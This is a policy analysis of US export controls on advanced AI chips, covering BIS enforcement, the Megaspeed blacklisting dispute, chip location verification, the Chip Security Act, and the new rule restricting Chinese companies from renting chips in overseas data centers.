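A worldwide license requirement would have added to BIS's workload. BIS already had a backlog of license applications, and *More Guards, No Guides* finds nothing in the 2027 request about reducing it. CSIS doubted in 2025 that BIS could keep an accurate running total for each country's cap. Officials who are busy approving routine orders from Poland and Chile have less time for a suspicious one from Singapore. The tiers would have helped most if BIS had processed the routine orders quickly, which depends on staff and software.

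Paying informants might stretch the budget further. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026. The bill would give whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An employee who packs servers into unmarked boxes can report details that don't appear in license applications, and rewards for such reports would work with or without tiers.

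### The dispute over Megaspeed

BIS can also act against a company by name. Buyers on its Entity List need a license for American goods, which officials normally refuse to grant. BIS added Megaspeed to the list on November 23, 2026, about two years after the investigation began.

Officials had plenty of warning about Megaspeed. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) summarizes the government's timeline, in which BIS agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected the company in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to look into the company. Senator Maria Cantwell later wrote that repeated national security warnings had begun that fall and that Commerce had put off acting on them.

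Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the disagreement public on November 13, 2026. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", as Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) quotes him. Bessent was not neutral, since his department was about to take credit for writing BIS's new chip rule. But Senator Pete Ricketts, who had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days, also said the other departments had supported the listing.

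House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department. Whether or not it did, Megaspeed may have benefited from a general freeze on new listings. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held off on Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

The listing may not change much. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 licenses, noticed that BIS had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to many goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's processors are mostly made in Taiwan, so he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate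 rule already gives BIS worldwide jurisdiction over advanced AI chips. On that reading, the listing moved Megaspeed from case-by-case license review, which it had faced for four days, to a presumption of denial. In any case, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

The Megaspeed affair supports both sides of the argument about tiers. A suspect company can keep buying chips while departments argue over whether to blacklist it, but under a license requirement it gets nothing until they agree, so the same delay would have worked against Megaspeed. However, BIS had Nvidia's sales records and had done an inspection by the summer of 2025, and it still took more than a year to act, so better records would not have shortened the delay much.

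### What partner governments can do

American officers can't search a warehouse in Malaysia without Malaysia's cooperation. The Diffusion Rule encouraged that cooperation by offering a larger cap, while the November 2026 rule relies more on threats.

Malaysia has begun to do more. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Power use can help inspectors decide which sites to check. Each H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, so a data center with 10,000 of them should draw about 14 megawatts when they are busy. If it draws two, the machines may be idle, still in their boxes or somewhere else. Dummy servers wouldn't hide the gap, because they use no power. But power use doesn't show who is using the machines, and a company that keeps its chips in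 a warehouse can say it hasn't installed them yet.

After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's government also said it would tell data centers not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Two of the seven are Malaysian. Unlike a refusal to sell more chips, such an order affects machines already in the country.

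Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for naming Malaysia and the four other countries as diversion risks. Without that evidence, cooperation is harder to secure, because governments can't easily fix a problem if they don't know what they did wrong.

### Checking where a chip is

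Inspectors and license officers rely on what buyers show them. Location verification would let officials time a chip's reply to a signal and calculate the farthest away it could be, since no signal travels faster than light.

A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Since the signal had to travel both ways, the chip can be no farther away than:

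$$\text{maximum distance} = \frac{\text{signal speed} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is within about 500 kilometers, or 750 if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so the chip can't be there.

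The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the key prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place. A smuggler can copy a serial number onto a sticker, but would have to extract the key from the chip to copy its identity.

The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that a chip has been smuggled. Busy networks and indirect cables delay replies, so a chip in Johor may look as if it were in China. A chip that is switched off, boxed up or cut off from the internet doesn't send a reply at all. In places near the Chinese border, such as Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometers away, the server has to be very close to the chip and the timing very tight. A chip in Johor can also pass the test even if all its users are in Beijing.

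Even so, the test would be useful in a case like Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors. If most of them responded from Southeast Asia, the suspicion of smuggling would largely disappear. If thousands did not respond for months, investigators would have a list of serial numbers to ask about.

Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the main bill on chip tracking, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

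On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. The requirement would have covered a company like Megaspeed, but a dealer who buys 200 chips through a reseller is unlikely to count as a neocloud or to install the software.

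Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. The House Select Committee on China presented it as a requirement for location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the Foreign Affairs Committee's text did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and that it let the commerce secretary waive some of the requirements.

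Under the passage of the Act quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce would choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism", and "periodic" inspections at the buyer's site would be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be random or at short notice, because otherwise a company can hide violations before the auditors come. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support that objection.

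By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the defense act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, but the bill was not yet law. The March text gave Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would cover chips shipped or transferred from then on and would not apply to chips already in China.

### Which smuggling could tiers reduce?

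Tiers could be most effective against companies that order tens of thousands of chips in a partner country while hiding who is behind them. The two biggest alleged schemes worked this way, so a rule that stopped such purchases might block a larger share of smuggled chips than of smugglers. But large schemes are easier for journalists and prosecutors to find. If small dealers move many more chips than anyone has noticed, tiers with a generous exception for small orders would miss much of the trade.

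Under any system, catching other kinds of diversion requires investigation. A manager at a manufacturer can help customers deceive the compliance staff even when the sale is licensed. An approved company can sell its machines and report them as scrapped. Smugglers who collect chips inside the United States bypass the tiers.

The November 2026 rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule for a small dealer in Malaysia, who has lost the exception for small orders, but looser almost everywhere else. Smugglers will probably respond by trying Poland or India, or by setting up an American parent company and staying in Malaysia. BIS's 25 officers abroad will have to detect these changes.

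## Can Chinese companies rent the chips instead?

Chinese companies have rented advanced AI chips abroad on a large scale, and until November 2026 the practice was widely considered legal. The November 2026 rule requires a license for many of these arrangements. BIS can probably stop the big leases that well-known Chinese groups sign in their own names, but it will struggle to find customers who hide their identity by renting through someone else.

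Renting undermines any policy that relies on trusted locations, because a company in Shenzhen can train its models on chips that never leave an approved partner's data center. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), knowing that the servers are in a friendly country "is no longer a complete compliance analysis".

### How much do they rent?

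ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* summarizes a Financial Times investigation from December 2025, which found that Tencent was the only user of Nvidia B200 chips at a data center near Osaka. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing software into AI data centers. Tencent had reserved most of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips through an intermediary in Tokyo, and a second site in Sydney would also mainly serve Tencent. Datasection confirmed only that it had a "large customer". It said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips.

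The US does not let Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips, so Tencent could not import them. It still got their computing power in Japan and Australia, which were both in tier 1, the Diffusion Rule's group of most trusted countries.

A much larger lease became public on September 30, 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from the American company Oracle for five years. The chips were in several data centers in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) puts the value at about $7 billion, with roughly 30 percent paid upfront. Neither company said which chips the lease covered, but Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* worked out the price:

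$$\frac{\$7{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000\ \text{chips} \times 5\ \text{years} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx \$1.60\ \text{per chip per hour}$$

An H100 cost about $2.80 an hour on a one-year contract in August, so the price fits older chips such as the H100 or H200 better than Blackwell. If the chips were all H100s, Tencent would have rented twice as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a whole country over three years. At their rated speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, although Oracle's chips were spread over several sites.

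On November 4 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had canceled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, Washington opposed the lease because Tencent would get the computing power, and Guangdong opposed it because Chinese chipmakers wouldn't get the order.

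Washington's objection is hard to reconcile with its own licenses. BIS had already approved sales of H200 or MI325X chips to Tencent in China. If Oracle's chips were of the same generation, then officials objected to Tencent renting, in Southeast Asia, the same kind of chips they had agreed it could buy for use in China.

Tom's Hardware names ByteDance and Alibaba as the largest clients of Southeast Asian data centers. It reports that Chinese companies use the capacity especially for training, which Chinese chips can't yet do well. ByteDance and Alibaba still have large contracts with American providers, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), and Oracle has several data centers in Malaysia that serve ByteDance.

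There is no reliable count of rented chips, but one company's legal leases in one country could supply much as computing power as a large part of the smuggling trade. CSIS projected that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough power for about 450,000 H100s, or two-thirds of Epoch AI's central estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The projection may prove wrong, and some of the capacity would probably be used for ordinary servers.

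The day before the Oracle cancellation, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had set its own limit, telling cloud customers to sell at least 51 percent of their capacity to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia had already cut the number of its Asian buyers by more than half, according to a July report cited in The Insider's *FT*. The 51 percent requirement would prevent a data center from serving mainly Chinese customers, as the one in Osaka reportedly did, but an operator with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies.

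### What the Diffusion Rule left open

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS focused on chip rentals for training frontier models. Tier 1 companies and validated companies could not offer these rentals to outsiders without BIS's permission. The control on model weights would have been a second barrier, because a Chinese company that trained such a model abroad anyway would have needed a license to send the weights to China.

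Chinese companies could still have rented chips to run finished models or to train models below the 10^26 threshold. BIS exempted published weights, so a developer that planned to release its model openly would have avoided the weights control too. An ordinary licensee under the country cap would have faced only the rental conditions that BIS wrote into its license.

When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it published a policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq, suppliers had to treat such training as a red flag, a sign that the chips might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could add a foreign company that did the training to the Entity List if the model could support those uses. But a red flag requires a supplier to investigate before selling and does not prohibit the sale. Datasection signed its contracts for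 Osaka and Sydney that summer.

### The new limit on data centers

The November 2026 rule adds a section to the export regulations, § 744.24, on data centers outside the United States. Anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to such a data center needs a license if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold using an H100's exact TPP of 15,832:

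$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758\ \text{H100s}$$

Press reports round this limit to 750. For newer chips, it is 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks hold 216 B300s, just under the limit, and a fourth rack would exceed it.

This threshold is low. At their rated speed, 758 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. They draw only about a megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The new limit covers running models as well as training them, so BIS is now trying to restrict ordinary commercial AI services that the Diffusion Rule would not have affected.

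The threshold depends on how much computing power restricted companies receive, regardless of the data center's size. The Malaysian company from the earlier examples, with 30,000 H100s in Johor, could rent restricted companies about 2.5 percent of its chips without a license. It couldn't get around the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only link is digital.

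BIS judges a customer by the headquarters of its ultimate parent, so Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for restricted companies. A data center that rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean startup is therefore over the limit if the startup uses them to train a model for Alibaba.

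To show that they did not know of a prohibited use, suppliers have to obtain the results of the data center's checks on its customers. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country, because BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. The checks are broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singaporean firm controlled by an individual in Shanghai would show up in the checks, but it might not have a Chinese parent company that triggers the license requirement.

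If a data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Even without that presumption, "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability of such use, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. Suppliers who ship without a license must also warn the recipient that it will need a license if it later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold.

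BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve some large leases. American operators are exempt from the licenses for Malaysia and the other four named countries, but not from this provision. Oracle would therefore need a license to put new chips into a data center that serves Tencent on the scale of the canceled lease.

The control does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. Under it, Tencent could still rent 100,000 chips in Texas. The hardware would stay where American officials can inspect it, but Tencent would get the same computing power.

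### Recommendation systems and existing leases

BIS exempted computing power used for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses the next video on TikTok or suggests products in an online shop. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Software that generates new content does not qualify. BIS reasoned that recommendations are a smaller threat to national security, which seems fair, but the same chips can run both kinds of software. An operator that rents 5,000 H100s to ByteDance for recommendations would need some way to check that ByteDance wasn't also using them to train a chatbot.

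Data centers that already provided restricted companies with computing power above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves open important questions about which existing arrangements qualify. It adds that operators' contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

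### Does BIS have the authority?

The new rule departs from BIS's old position that a cloud provider exports nothing when it rents out computing power. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without one. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both BIS's old advice and its support for the bill.

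The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This claim is most convincing for new shipments, because BIS already requires licenses for goods based on what the buyer will do with them, and a condition on who may use an exported chip is similar.

The argument is weaker for a chip that is already in Johor when its owner signs up a Chinese customer. The chip doesn't move, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which it does regulate. The argument is weakest for services that began before the rule, since there may be neither a shipment nor a change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition a license for those services would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS would punish an operator that defied the rule mainly by blocking its next delivery of chips.

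BIS also claims that some past deployments were already illegal. The headquarters test of October 2023 applies to chips that are "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now interprets that phrase to include a remote customer who uses more than half of a data center's computing power. It wrote that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about past deployments as "significant but contestable". BIS's reading has some support. If a data center buys all its chips to serve Tencent, it is buying them "for" Tencent in an ordinary sense, much as a middleman would.

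But several facts count against it. The example in the BIS regulation is a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad, not a Chinese customer of another company's cloud. In 2023 BIS asked the public how it should deal with rented computing power, which it would have had little reason to do if it had just restricted the practice. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop ongoing use if they were otherwise following the export rules.

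If Tencent was the only user of the Osaka data center, BIS's reading suggests that the chips there needed a license from the start, although Datasection says Commerce had approved their use. Operators and suppliers in a similar position can either report conduct they believed was lawful, or stay silent and risk a heavier penalty if the courts agree with BIS.

### Is renting better than selling?

The best argument for renting is that the owner can cut off access. Datasection's contracts reportedly let it end the service if US rules change, and the chips would stay in Osaka and Sydney. If BIS changes its policy after an H200 has reached Shenzhen, it can only refuse to license further exports.

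Renting also gives the operator the customer's name, a contract and a record of use, which BIS can ask to see, whereas smuggled chips come with no such records. If Chinese companies can rent legally, they have less reason to pay several times the American price for smuggled servers.

Chinese customers bring operators substantial revenue, as Oracle's $7 billion lease shows. Tencent's capital spending rose 176 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to about $7.9 billion, partly because it was prepaying for computing power. But losing a Chinese customer costs an operator little while chips are scarce. Oracle reported in September that its AI processors were 97.9 percent utilized and that customers were renewing at a 20 percent premium. Datasection thought it might at worst have to stop operations for "say, a week" before it found new customers.

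The strongest objection is that switching off the service may come too late. A customer can train a model, download the weights and run them in China. Ending the lease would stop the customer from training another model on those chips, but the customer would still have the first. Each training job moved abroad also frees chips in China for other work, including military work.

Usage records are also of limited help to officials, because an operator can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but not necessarily what the model is for. Operators have a financial reason not to ask, especially if one customer pays for most of the data center. Military-civil fusion is as much of a problem when a Chinese company rents chips as when it buys them.

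As with controls on partners, the case for restricting rentals is much stronger for Blackwell chips than for the H200, which the US government licenses for sale in China. BIS could treat the two differently when it reviews licenses, but the 12 million TPP threshold applies to both.

### What can BIS detect?

The rule should work best on the largest leases. Oracle's lease would have been about 130 times the threshold if the chips were H100s. A lease of that size involves lawyers, lenders and suppliers, who would all have reason to ask for a license. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are easy to identify when they sign in their own names. If they account for most of the rented computing power, BIS could restrict much of the trade without catching every small customer.

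Customers that lie are harder to detect. A Chinese company could have a firm in Singapore rent the chips and pass on the login details. The data center would record a Singaporean customer and give the supplier a complete but false answer. The presumption of knowledge helps when an operator refuses to answer, but does little when the answer is false and plausible. Payments may be a better clue, because renting 758 H100s at $2.80 an hour each costs about $19 million a year, a large sum for a new company with no obvious product.

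A company could also rent from several unrelated operators. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten data centers, it would have 7,000 chips while each data center stayed below the threshold. This would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between the chips, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". But it would work well for running finished models, because each site can answer users' requests on its own.

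Suppliers can put the most pressure on operators that still want more chips. An operator whose building is full can take on a Chinese customer after the last delivery, when no supplier is asking about its customers. It would need a license for the change of use, but BIS would have to learn about the new customer from an audit, an informant or the press. Before the rule existed, the Financial Times learned of both Tencent leases from people who knew about the deals.
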